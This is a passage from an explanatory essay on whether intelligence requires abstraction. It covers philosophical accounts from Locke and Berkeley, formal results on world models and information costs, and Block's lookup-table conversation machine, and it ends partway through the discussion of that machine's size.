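# Abstraction in artificial and natural intelligence, and whether any intelligent system does without it

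## What abstraction means and what it would take to do without it

To abstract is to treat different things as the same for some purpose and ignore their differences. The word "abstraction" also names the result, such as the category "dog". Many philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists think no intelligent being could lack it. *Making Abstraction Concrete* (2026), a paper on the design of interactive software, calls it in passing "the foundation of intelligence". Whether that is true of people, animals and machines alike is less settled than the phrase suggests, partly because writers use "abstraction" for several different abilities.

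### A mapping made for a purpose

A post office clerk pricing a parcel ignores the colour of the wrapping, the sender's name and the contents, and looks only at weight, size and destination. A box of books and a box of tinned fish therefore cost the same to send if they match on all three. In mathematical terms, the clerk applies a many-to-one function from parcels to prices, which means that many different parcels can have the same price. A customs officer needs to know the contents and cares much less about the weight, so the officer sorts the same two boxes differently.

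*Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) gives a definition of this type, in which abstraction is a function $f: \mathcal{C} \to \mathcal{A}$ from concrete instances to abstract features. For example, a person recognises a dog by features such as "four-legged" and disregards the colour of its fur. The definition needs the term "many-to-one" because the notation alone would also allow a function that gave every dog a feature of its own and so grouped nothing.

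Purpose belongs in it too, and Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, shows how to make that exact. He defines an abstraction as a small set of summary variables, $a$, that can answer a chosen set of questions about a much larger system, $x$. His example comes from school physics: a uniform mass rolling along a frictionless plane. A real mass and a real plane contain trillions of atoms, while the textbook version needs only a mass, a position, a velocity, an acceleration and an angle. To test the summary, one assumes nothing about the system beyond what the summary fixes, and compares the answers that follow with the true ones:

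$$\mathcal{L}_Q(x,a) = \mathcal{D}\,[\,Q(p(x)) \,\|\, Q(m(a))\,]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the true probability distribution over the system's detailed states, $m(a)$ is the most non-committal distribution that agrees with the summary, $Q$ is a question, and $\mathcal{D}$ measures how far apart the two distributions' answers are. If the result is zero, the summary is as good as the full detail for answering that question. If it is above zero, programmers say the abstraction "leaks", meaning that the detail it ignores affects the outcome anyway. How good a summary is therefore depends on the questions people want to answer with it. For example, the price of a parcel is all you need to know what to charge, but it leaves out almost everything about what is in the box.

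### Three senses of the word

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou distinguished six senses of "abstraction", which *On abstraction* lists with short definitions. Two are easy to confuse: the ability to behave alike towards the members of a category, and the summary representation in the mind that may or may not underlie that behaviour. Another sense concerns abstract concepts such as justice, as opposed to physical things such as chairs. That contrast is a separate topic, since physical things can also be abstracted over, as the clerk does with parcels. Three senses are enough to address whether intelligence requires abstraction.

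In its weakest sense, abstraction is a *shared response*: a system reacts in the same way to different inputs, whatever happens inside it. A mechanical thermostat set to 19 degrees turns the boiler on at 18 degrees and at 11. The metal strip inside it bends by a different amount at each temperature, so the only thing in the device that stays the same across cold rooms is the closed switch, which is the response itself.

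An *invariant representation* is an internal state that stays the same across different inputs of the same kind and that drives behaviour. Edge detectors in many vision programs provide an example. One detector becomes active whenever brightness changes sharply along a vertical line at one spot in the image, whether that line is the side of a door or the side of a face. Later stages of the program use that activity to trace outlines. The thermostat has no such intermediate state. But the detector's activity can only represent a vertical edge at that spot. The program cannot apply it to an edge elsewhere, or combine it with something else to represent that an edge is missing.

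A *recombinable concept* is a representation that its owner can apply to new things and combine with other representations. A person who has the concept "red" can call an apple or a stranger's coat red, and can also think of a coat that is not red or a red piano that nobody has built. *Abstraction and the Origin of General Ideas* (Laurence and Margolis, 2012) calculates how much this ability saves. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ possible combinations, so 100 features yield $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. A mind could not hold a separate, unstructured representation for each combination, but it needs only 100 parts and a way to join them if it builds the combinations itself.

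An animal or a program can abstract in one of these senses but not in another, so two people may agree on every fact about a bee and still disagree about whether it abstracts.

### Representation, generalisation, compression and world models

A representation is a state that stands for something, and it does not have to be general. The name "Bucephalus" stands only for Alexander the Great's horse, and a mind could hold any number of such names without treating any two things as the same.

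Generalisation means applying what one has learned from old cases to new ones. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), which tests the reasoning of video models, defines abstraction as the extraction of "generalizable patterns and rules from particular instances", which makes successful generalisation part of the meaning. But a child who decides that every four-legged animal is a dog has abstracted, and generalises badly by calling a cat a dog. A learner might also generalise without forming a summary of past cases, by comparing each new case with stored individual ones, which psychologists call exemplars. Gentner and Hoyos, quoted in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), make the relation clearer by defining abstraction as "decreasing the specificity (and thereby increasing the scope) of a concept". On this definition, dropping detail widens a concept's scope, and the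 wider scope may or may not be useful.

*Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* describes abstraction as "information compression and generalization", and psychologists whom *Distributional Measures of Semantic Abstraction* cites speak of "information reduction". The second phrase is better because compression can shorten something without losing any information. A ZIP file is shorter than the original document, but the document can be recovered in full, and two different documents never produce the same ZIP file. Millidge requires an abstraction not only to be shorter but also to drop only what is irrelevant to the questions at hand.

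A world model is information inside an agent that lets one predict how the agent's actions will affect its surroundings. In principle, this information could be complete. A simulator that tracked every atom in a room would predict what happens when somebody opens the window, without grouping any different states together. A thermostat does group states, because it responds the same way to many of them, but it contains nothing from which to predict how the boiler will affect the room.

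### Locke, Berkeley and the origin of general ideas

The English philosopher John Locke gave the classic account of how a mind learns to abstract in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690). He held that everything that exists is particular, and that a child's first ideas are of particular people, such as its nurse and its mother. When the child later notices that other things resemble them, it forms the idea "man" by leaving out what is peculiar to each person and keeping what they have in common. It forms the idea "animal" by also leaving out the human shape and keeping life, sense and spontaneous motion.

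Locke also gave three reasons why people could not rely on a separate name for each thing. No memory could hold a name for every sheep, leaf and grain of sand. Such names would be useless for talking to anyone who had not met the same things. And knowledge, though it starts from particular things, grows by general views. These reasons apply to creatures with limited memories who need to talk and to learn, and leave open what a creature without those limits or needs would do. Locke also thought that some reasoning was possible without general ideas. In a passage that Berkeley later quoted, he denied that animals can abstract but allowed that they have some reason, though "only in particular ideas".

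The Irish philosopher George Berkeley, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), replied that he could find no such ideas in his own mind. Any man he imagined was tall, short or middle-sized, and any hand had some particular shape and colour. He accepted general ideas and denied only *abstract* general ideas. He thought every idea is particular and becomes general when somebody makes it stand for all others of its sort. A geometer who shows how to cut a line in two draws a black line an inch long, and that line represents every line. Berkeley foresaw the objection that a proof about one triangle might not hold for all of them. He answered that the triangle in the diagram may have a right angle and two equal sides, but the proof makes no use of either fact.

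That answer removes one sort of mental object but still relies on abstraction as defined above, because a geometer who makes no use of the right angle is ignoring a difference between triangles for the purpose of a proof. It also leaves a gap. As Buckner points out in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), the geometer needs some way to be sure that only the relevant features of the triangle entered into the reasoning, and that the examples considered were varied enough to represent the whole class.

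Laurence and Margolis raise a similar objection to both philosophers. If a child is to get the general idea "white" from seeing snowballs, the child's mind must already represent snowballs in some way. If it represents a snowball as cold, round and white, it already has general representations, including "white". If it represents each snowball only as "this" or "that", it has no basis for grouping them. If it represents the whiteness of each snowball as a separate item, it must notice that these items are alike. Its representation of that likeness is then either general or one more particular item, which it must compare with other likenesses, without end. The remaining option, a single unstructured representation for each whole scene, requires the astronomical number of representations calculated above and still gives the child no way to pick out the whiteness.

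They conclude that the best explanation, though not a proven one, is that some general representations are innate. They grant that a purely causal process might account for general representations instead, though they find the idea mysterious. In their account, abstraction can still lead from narrow general representations, such as one shade of red, to broader ones, such as "red". Buckner, who defends the empiricist side, argues that artificial neural networks now show how a mostly general-purpose learning mechanism can form categories from experience. But he agrees that a mind with no general resources for perception, memory or attention would learn nothing.

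This argument is about where general representations come from. A creature born with all the general representations it would ever have would treat different white things alike without going through Locke's process. The argument does count against a mind that starts with only particulars and gets everything else by noticing similarities among them. Any two things are similar in countless ways, so such a mind needs a prior standard for which similarities matter.

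### Symbolic and connectionist systems

A symbolic system is a program that applies explicit rules to discrete symbols, and its programmers choose most of those symbols. A medical program might contain the symbol FEVER and a rule that a patient with FEVER and RASH needs a test for measles. It can combine FEVER with any other symbol that its rules allow, which resembles recombining concepts. But the program is using an abstraction that a programmer made by deciding in advance that 38.4 degrees and 39.7 degrees would both count as FEVER.

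A connectionist system is a network of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, or weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes how one works. Each unit multiplies each signal it receives by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Training starts with random weights. For each example, a learning procedure compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network may also give correct outputs for examples it wasn't trained on. Nobody writes the categories into the network by hand, although the trainer chooses the examples and the desired outputs.

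It is often hard to establish what such a network has learned. In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland trained one to produce the past tense of English verbs. It learned 460 verbs in about 200 rounds, did fairly well on new ones, and for a time produced forms like "broked", as children do. Pinker and Prince objected that it did poorly on some new regular verbs, and took this as a sign that networks match patterns and cannot master a general rule. The network clearly gave shared responses, but the two sides disagreed about whether it had anything that would apply to any verb. Today's large language models are also connectionist systems, but they differ so much from the 1986 network in size and training that its failures are poor evidence about them. The symbolic and connectionist families also don't exclude each other. Some researchers build hybrids, and some connectionists hold that the brain is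 a network on which a symbolic processor runs.

### A definition of intelligence that leaves the question open

Some definitions of intelligence require abstraction. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes one from the psychologist Lewis Terman, "The ability to carry on abstract thinking", and another that equates intelligence with "the capacity for abstraction". If either is right, every intelligent system has abstraction by definition, and there is no need to examine animals or machines to establish this. Tests can make the same assumption. Success at Raven's progressive matrices, a widely used test in which people complete a sequence of shapes, depends heavily on spotting abstract patterns, so a low score cannot show that a system without abstraction is unintelligent.

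In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for a definition of intelligence that would not depend on any particular senses, goals or hardware. Their definition is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, adds that the range must include possibilities that nobody can wholly anticipate, so mastering one fixed, known environment does not count. Taken together, the two papers define an agent as intelligent to the degree that it reaches its goals across varied and new situations, by whatever means.

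*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) reports a rival definition by the AI researcher Pei Wang, which requires the agent to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Every real agent works under these limits, but including them in the definition excludes any system with unlimited memory from the start, and unlimited memory is the most obvious hypothetical substitute for abstraction. Limits on memory and time are better stated as a separate premise.

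### What a counterexample must show

A counterexample has to be intelligent by the working definition, which rules out a device that does one thing well in one setting. It also cannot rely on abstractions supplied from outside. If a designer has already sorted the world into categories for it, the designer has done the abstracting. The other requirements depend on which sense of "abstraction" is meant.

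A system without shared responses would have to reach its goals in many new situations while acting differently in any two situations that differed at all. A single pair of different situations that led to the same action would show that the system has shared responses, as when a lizard runs in the same way from two different shadows.

Showing that a system lacks invariant representations requires looking inside it, because a shared response can come about in many ways. Researchers have to show that no internal state both stays constant across inputs of a kind and drives what the system does. This is hard to show, because the state may be a pattern spread over thousands of units that no single unit reveals. Researchers can also make the opposite error and mistake a state for an invariant representation because it accompanies a category. It counts as one only if changing it also changes behaviour.

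An intelligent system without recombinable concepts would cope with varied and new situations but fail whenever a task required it to apply a familiar representation to an unfamiliar thing or combine two representations for the first time. Locke described animals as having some reason but no general ideas, which makes them an early candidate. Such failures are fairly easy to test for. It is harder to show that the system is intelligent despite them, because the more new combinations it fails on, the fewer new situations it can handle.

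## Formal arguments that a capable agent must abstract

Some arguments derive the need for abstraction from a general fact about an agent, such as the size of its memory, the amount of experience it has had or the range of goals it can achieve, rather than from studies of particular animals or machines. They support the claim that agents must abstract in different senses of the word, and several support it only in a weaker sense than their conclusions suggest.

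### Counting situations and actions

A camera with 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, can produce $2^{10,000}$ different images, a number with more than 3,000 digits. If an agent has fewer internal states than that, at least two images must put the agent in the same state, just as at least two people in a group of thirteen must have birthdays in the same month.

For single images, an agent can easily escape this condition. A memory of 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, has $2^{10,000}$ states, so even a cheap computer could be in a different state for each possible image. A complete record of the camera's images grows with time, but at ten images a second, a day's record takes up only about one gigabyte. However, no machine could store a separate instruction for each possible image. Such a list, called a lookup table, would have $2^{10,000}$ entries, and the observable universe contains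 only about $10^{80}$ atoms.

An argument based on counting actions does not depend on how much an agent can remember. Suppose a robot has 20 joints and can set each one to 1,000 different angles, which gives it $10^{60}$ possible commands. If it always responds to the same image with the same command, it must give at least one command in response to $10^{2,950}$ or more different images.

The counting argument doesn't determine which images share a command. A robot that assigned commands to images at random would satisfy it, and might respond to a staircase as it does to an open door. The argument therefore shows only that some inputs get the same response, as they do even in a thermostat. It gives no reason to expect the grouping to be useful.

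### Learning from a limited number of cases

Suppose a learner sees a million of these images, each labeled "door open" or "door closed", and then a new image without a label. Of all the ways to label the full set of $2^{10,000}$ images consistently with the million known labels, exactly half label the new image as "open", because each of these has a counterpart that differs only in labeling it "closed". If the learner assumes nothing about how images relate to each other, the million labels don't help it label the new one. To do better than guessing, it has to assume that some unseen images resemble some seen ones in the way that matters.

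*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) gives the everyday example of a hiker who sees an unfamiliar owl and still recognizes it as an owl. But the hiker might do this by comparing the bird with exemplars, the individual owls already in memory, which would not require an internal state representing owls in general.

Some learners can generalise without giving any two cases the same response. For example, someone who has found that a spring stretches two centimetres per kilogram can predict its stretch under an untried weight, and the prediction is different for every weight. One rule covers all the weights without grouping any of them together. The argument from limited data therefore shows that a learner must carry something over from old cases to new ones, but not whether that is a summary, a rule or a measure of similarity. The argument also applies only to learning.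 A creature born with all its responses would not need to generalise from its own experience, although natural selection would have shaped those responses on a limited number of past cases.

### A robot that has to learn chess

In *On the necessity of abstraction*, the roboticist Konidaris (2019) makes the stronger claim that a general-purpose agent has to build a new description of the world for each kind of task. His example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess in about four hours by playing against itself. It had no specialist chess knowledge, but its designers gave it the board as an 8 by 8 array, in which each square was empty or held one of twelve kinds of piece, and the legal moves as its actions. Konidaris points out that this description contains everything relevant to chess and nothing else, so the designers had already done part of the abstraction.

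A general-purpose robot would have no such help. It would see high-resolution colour images of the board and could act only by driving the motors in its joints. Konidaris shows three photographs of chessboards that look very different but have the pieces in the same position. To play chess, the robot has to cope with changes in viewing angle, lighting, background and the style of the pieces. Its designers cannot prepare a description for every task, because the same robot should also be able to juggle or book a flight. Evolution cannot have given people a description of chess either, since nothing like chess appears in our evolutionary history.

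Konidaris states the problem in the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Researchers in this field usually describe an agent's problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP:

$$M = (S, A, R, T, \gamma)$$

$S$ is the set of states the world can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions. $R$ gives the reward for each step, $T$ gives the probability of each next state after an action, and $\gamma$ sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones. "Markov" means that the probabilities in $T$ depend only on the current state and action. Konidaris treats everything a general robot could ever do as one enormous MDP. Its states are whatever the sensors can register, its actions are whatever the motors can do, and only the reward changes from task to task. He concedes that this is too simple because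 real robots never see the full state of the world.

A *state abstraction* maps the states in $S$ to a smaller set, and the agent treats states that map to the same member as equivalent. In the chess case, it maps each photograph to a position on the board. An *action abstraction* combines many small actions into a larger one. The standard form, called an option, has three parts: the states in which the agent can start it, a rule for choosing the small actions, and a condition for stopping. "Move the pawn from e2 to e4" could be an option that starts when the pawn is on e2 and the gripper is empty, continues through hundreds of motor commands, and stops when the pawn is on e4.

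Abel describes a hiker who can plan a route back to a tent using only six states, such as being at the bridge or at the camp, while ignoring the clouds and the birds. To test the effect of a bad abstraction, he simulated a grid of four rooms, treated each room as a single state, and gave four learning algorithms options for moving around. All four quickly found a near-optimal route when given one well-chosen option per room, but learning failed even after a million steps when the options were chosen at random. Abel had computed the good options from the known solution, so the experiment does not show that an agent could find them itself. His thesis also reports a proof that finding the options that make planning fastest is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in a reasonable time for all large problems.

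The example of Konidaris's robot is a better reason than counting to expect invariant representations. The robot cannot send the same commands to its motors for all three boards, because the pawn is in a different place relative to its arm each time. The choice of move should stay the same, though, and that choice comes somewhere between the picture and the motors. Recombinable concepts would also help, for the reason Laurence and Margolis give. There are up to $13^{64}$, or about $10^{71}$, ways to fill the 64 squares, most of them impossible in a real game. A player who represents pieces and squares separately can understand a position with a knight on a square where they have never seen one.

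However, Konidaris does not prove his claim that building such a description is "the only computationally feasible way" to learn chess from images. Deep neural networks are an obvious challenge to it, since they had learned to play many Atari video games directly from pixels without being given a state abstraction. He replies that such a network passes each image through many layers and chooses its action from the last layer alone, which favors turning the image into a more useful form. He thinks these networks probably succeed partly because they abstract. That is plausible, but researchers can only confirm it by looking inside the networks.

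### When telling situations apart has a price

Counting gives no reason for an agent to group situations usefully. Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, supply one by putting a price on information. They assume that an agent benefits from fitting its actions to the situation, but that each bit of information it uses to do so costs something. Writing $w$ for the situation and $a$ for the action, the agent chooses the probabilities $p(a|w)$ that maximise

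$$\mathbb{E}[U(w,a)] - \frac{1}{\beta} I(W;A)$$

The first term is the average payoff, or utility. $I(W;A)$, the mutual information, measures how much somebody who saw only the agent's action would learn, on average, about the situation. It is zero if the agent acts the same way everywhere. The number $\beta$ sets the price, which is high when $\beta$ is small. The solution is

$$p(a|w) = \frac{p(a)\,e^{\beta U(w,a)}}{Z(w)}$$

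where $p(a)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$ across all situations, and $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The agent starts from its general habits and shifts towards whatever pays best in the present situation. The lower the price of information, the further it shifts.

A small example shows how this can lead to abstraction. Suppose a doctor sees four equally common infections, two bacterial and two fungal. A drug made for one infection scores 1 point against it. A broad antibacterial or antifungal drug scores 0.9 against either infection of its type. Any drug scores 0 against infections it doesn't target. Each bit of information the doctor uses about the patient subtracts $\lambda$ points. Identifying the exact infection takes two bits, and identifying its type takes one. If the doctor follows a fixed rule without randomising, treating each infection separately scores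 $1 - 2\lambda$ on average, treating by type scores $0.9 - \lambda$, and giving everybody the same broad drug scores 0.45, because it works for half the patients.

| Price per bit | One drug per infection | One drug per type | Same drug for everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Treating by type is best when the price of information is between 0.1 and 0.45. The doctor then ignores the difference between the two bacterial infections because knowing it would gain only 0.1 points, less than the price of finding out. When the price is below 0.1, the doctor does better to treat all four infections separately.

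The full solution allows the agent to randomise, which makes some of these changes gradual. If each bit of information used takes 0.45 points off the score, a doctor with a fixed rule scores the same whether they treat by type or give everybody the same drug. A doctor who can randomise does best by choosing the right type of drug four times out of five, as if relying on a test that is sometimes wrong. This uses only about 0.28 bits and earns about 0.59 points after the deduction.

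In other cases the change is sudden. Genewein and Braun simulated an agent with two equally likely tasks. Each task had its own best action, worth 1 for that task and 0 for the other, and a compromise action was worth 0.7 for both. When the penalty for using information, $1/\beta$, was small, the agent chose the best action for each task. As the penalty rose, it made more and more mistakes, until at about $1/\beta = 0.55$ it switched abruptly towards the compromise, which it soon used for both tasks.

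An agent may drop distinctions even when there is almost no penalty for using information. In another simulation, the agent coloured cells in a 3 by 3 grid. One task gave a point for each black cell, provided that one row and one column stayed white, so the best patterns had four black cells. Another task rewarded any pattern with exactly four black cells. Every best pattern for the first task was also a best pattern for the second, so the agent used the same patterns for both and did not need to know which task it was doing.

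The model therefore explains why an agent would group situations by the action they require. But it concerns only shared responses, because $I(W;A)$ relates situations to actions and does not measure anything in between. Genewein and Braun also suggest interpreting the information penalty as a limit on how much information passes through the agent's senses. Under that interpretation, the agent's internal states would lose the same distinctions as its behaviour.

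Mutual information is also a poor measure of how hard a decision is to make. Whether White can force a win from a given chess position is a yes-or-no question, so the answer carries at most one bit, but working it out may take an enormous calculation. An agent that used few bits in this sense could still need a lot of memory and time. The best grouping also has to be found, and the usual method for solving the equations repeatedly calculates the payoff of every action in every situation, which Genewein and Braun acknowledge can take a lot of computation. A limited agent could not always do this for itself, although evolution or long training might leave it with a good approximation.

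### Theorems about world models

Another family of arguments starts from what an agent can achieve. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, meaning that one can work out from its choices how its environment behaves.

The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward. It has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that do not change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy, a fixed rule for choosing an action given the goal and what has happened so far. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then the front door, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the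 longest sequence. The agent counts as capable if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as an ideal agent would.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a lift button works seven times out of ten, and the agent must press it 100 times. It can aim either for at most $r$ successes or for more than $r$, and its first action shows which it has chosen. When $r$ is 50, a capable agent will aim for more than 50, and when $r$ is 90 it will aim for at most 90. Its choice switches at around 70, from which an observer can infer that the button works about 70 per cent of the time. Repeating this for every state and action gives an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each true probability $P$, with an error of at most

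$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the lift button, with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and about 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001. At the greater depth, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an ideal one must encode the probability to within about 0.02. The bound is less informative for rare events. For an event that happens once in a thousand tries, with $\delta = 0.1$ and depth 101, the error could be nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent might have no information about whether the event ever happens.

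Richens and colleagues also tried the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the estimates were still fairly accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Richens and colleagues also prove, however, that if an agent looks only one step ahead, its choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities, even if it is perfect. To choose between two buttons, it only has to know which one is more likely to work, so it will make the same choice whether they work 90 and 80 per cent of the time or 20 and 10 per cent. An agent can therefore be optimal at immediate tasks without a world model of this kind, though it would be a very limited agent under the working definition of intelligence.

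Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes the assumptions that the agent is deterministic and that it sees the full state of its environment. For agents that randomise, the result requires $\delta$ to be below one half, because an agent with a larger $\delta$ could answer every bet by tossing a coin and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents, each offering a choice between only two sequences.

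The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the agent can achieve the goals in the proof by moving at random, since there is no time limit and it will eventually reach every state. It only has to choose the more likely bet at the start, and it could win without ever knowing that it had. He notes that the theorem might fail if the agent were penalized for being slow. The theorem does fail if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state of the world, because an agent that can't tell states apart can meet such goals without knowing the probabilities.

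The theorem is less surprising than it first appears because the goals the proof relies on are in effect questions about probabilities, and an agent that answers them well must contain information about probabilities. An agent could be good at finding food and avoiding predators but bad at betting on whether something will happen more than 70 times in 100. The theorem would not apply to that agent, which might still be intelligent by the working definition. Richens and colleagues also say they prove only that the information is present in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

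### What an agent's memory must keep apart

In these theorems the agent acts in one environment. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that could be in any of several environments, or domains, and isn't told which. They ask when its memory must distinguish the domains.

Suppose that two domains require different actions in the same state for the same goal. The agent can do nearly as well as possible in both only if its memory tends to differ between them when it reaches that state. More exactly, Yamin and colleagues prove this for any agent whose total shortfall from the best possible performance is less than

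$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\gamma^{T}\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the minimum probability that a good agent reaches the critical state, $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is how much value a wrong action loses there, and $\gamma^{T}$ discounts later rewards.

They illustrate this with ForkWorld, a simulated corridor that leads to a fork. The goal specifies whether the agent should take the upper or lower arm, but in one of the two domains the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. An agent without memory reached the right end in only 19 per cent of trials. The success rate was 88 per cent for an agent that could see its last three steps, and 75 and 78 per cent for two agents with recurrent networks, which carry information forward from step to step. When the agents first arrived at the fork, their internal states didn't indicate which domain they were in, because nothing in the corridor distinguished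 the two. After they had tried one arm and come back, a simple classifier could identify the domain from the internal states of the agents with memory at least 97 per cent of the time, compared with half the time for the agent without memory.

Lack of memory cannot explain all of these differences. Choosing an arm at random would have succeeded half the time, so the 19 per cent success rate also reflects trouble in training, which Yamin and colleagues attribute to contradictory signals from the two domains. A recurrent network that received the current domain as an input still reached only 78 per cent.

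For abstraction, the more interesting domains are those the memory does not have to distinguish. Yamin and colleagues call two domains control-equivalent if the same actions are near-optimal in both, for every goal and in every state. For example, two versions of ForkWorld might differ only in how quickly an agent drifts back to the corridor after a wrong turn, while the best action is always the same. Their theorem does not require an agent's memory to distinguish such versions, but it does not require the memory to merge them either. An agent penalized for each bit of memory would do well to merge them, while an agent with memory to spare could keep a separate record of each.

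Another theorem in the paper connects memory with world models. If an agent's memory contains enough information to predict how well each action would do on a set of one-step tests, it also contains enough to recover approximately what each action will lead to. This is a strong premise, since the tests are already about the immediate results of actions. In ForkWorld, a decoder that read the internal state of one recurrent network mispredicted the next position at the fork 17 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for always guessing the most common outcome.

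### States that the researcher has already chosen

All these theorems start from a given set of states, and the choice of states already determines which differences count. A room might have a lamp that is on or off and a fly that is on the left or right wall. If the researcher includes all four combinations as states, an agent that is capable in the sense of Richens and colleagues must encode how the fly moves, since some of the goals will involve the fly. If the researcher includes only the lamp's states, and the fly has no effect on the lamp, the theorem requires only a model of the lamp.

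The theorem does not require the agent in either case to ignore any difference between the states it is given. If anything, the better the agent is and the deeper its goals, the more accurately it must encode what happens in each state. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they recover how the environment changes over time but not how the agent represents its states. The theorem therefore supports the need for world models, which is distinct from the need for abstraction.

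Richens and colleagues raise a related objection to the good regulator theorem, a 1970 result often summarised as showing that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. They say the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller follows a deterministic policy. That policy could be to do the same thing in every state, which would be the most extreme kind of shared response and would contain no information about how the environment behaves.

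One could argue from world models to abstraction by adding a premise. Suppose the states are chess positions, but the agent sees photographs of them and is equally capable whichever photograph of a position it starts from. Then its bets must switch at about the same point for all photographs of the same position, so it responds to many different images in the same way. But this conclusion depends mostly on the added premise of equal capability across photographs, which is what Konidaris asks of his robot.

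Another argument could combine world models with counting. If the states were the images from the 100 by 100 pixel camera, an agent could not store a separate probability for each pair of images, so it would have to generate its predictions from something much shorter. This might involve ignoring detail, but if the world follows simple laws, a short program could in principle predict every pixel. Abel suggests that in such a world, abstraction may amount to recovering those laws from experience. The further claim that different learners would recover the same laws is called the natural abstraction hypothesis. A law that predicts everything exactly is a form of compression, but like a ZIP file, it does not have to treat any two states as the same.

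### Abel's conjecture and how one might test it

At the end of his thesis, Abel conjectures that the most effective learners will abstract in some form, even if nobody designs them to and they have no separate component for it. He argues that an agent learns faster when it specialises in the kinds of world it is likely to meet, and he suspects that specialising always involves abstraction. A simpler description of the world makes learning easier but may leave out something the agent needs, so the best learners have to balance these two effects.

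Abel recognises that allowing abstraction to be implicit could make the conjecture untestable. If an agent does well without any visible abstraction, a defender can always reply that the abstraction must be hidden inside it, so there has to be a way to check. Abel proposes looking for compression, since information theory provides ways to measure how much information a system keeps. He leaves the details of the test open, though they matter a good deal.

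Almost every agent, including a thermostat, would pass a test for abstraction that compared only its inputs and actions, because there are usually far fewer actions than inputs. Researchers would have to measure the internal states that come before the action. Because compression can be lossless, the test would also have to detect whether the agent has discarded information.

That version could fail in the other direction. An agent might keep a full record of its experience alongside a summary, and make its decisions from the summary. Someone who measured only the total amount of information in its memory would wrongly conclude that it does not abstract. To find the summary, researchers would have to change parts of the agent's internal state and see which changes affect its behavior. The conjecture would be in doubt if they found an effective learner whose choices depended on its whole detailed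 record, with no smaller set of internal variables between that record and its motor commands.

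## Imagined machines and minds that store every case

A system that acts directly on its full record, without summarizing it, would be the clearest exception to the claim that intelligence requires abstraction. Nobody has built one that copes with a wide range of situations, but the philosopher Ned Block imagined one. A simple learning algorithm and a character in a short story by Jorge Luis Borges also seem to come close.

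### Block's conversation machine

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and with a machine for, say, an hour, and tries to tell which is which. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, considers every conversation that people could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because typing speed is limited. A large team of programmers picks out the conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would, and stores them in the machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. When the judge answers, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences. In a leaner version, the programmers store one reply for each possible conversation history, which makes the machine a lookup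 table.

Block argues against the view that anything able to respond sensibly to whatever people say to it is intelligent. His machine has that ability, but he thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He accepts that Martians with very different minds could be intelligent, so the process need not be like ours.

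If Block is right that his machine is no more intelligent than a toaster, it isn't a counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires abstraction. He tentatively suggests that it may not use abstract principles to learn and solve problems. But Legg and Hutter define intelligence only by results, and a machine that could hold any conversation for an hour would score well on conversation. Anyone who accepts their definition still has to explain why the machine isn't a counterexample.

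### How big the table would be

Suppose each message has 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are $10{,}000^{20} = 10^{80}$ such strings, most of them gibberish. If one in $10^{40}$ is sensible, the judge has $10^{40}$ sensible messages to choose from at each turn, and five turns give

$$(10^{40})^5 = 10^{200}$$

possible histories. The machine's own messages do not add to the number, because the table fixes them. Each atom in the observable universe would have to store about $10^{120}$ replies. A judge who might also type gibberish would raise the number of histories to $10^{400}$.

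A conversation lasting a full hour would require far more stored replies. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist McDermott (2013) allows longer messages and arrives at more than $10^{17,000}$ points at which the machine needs a reply.

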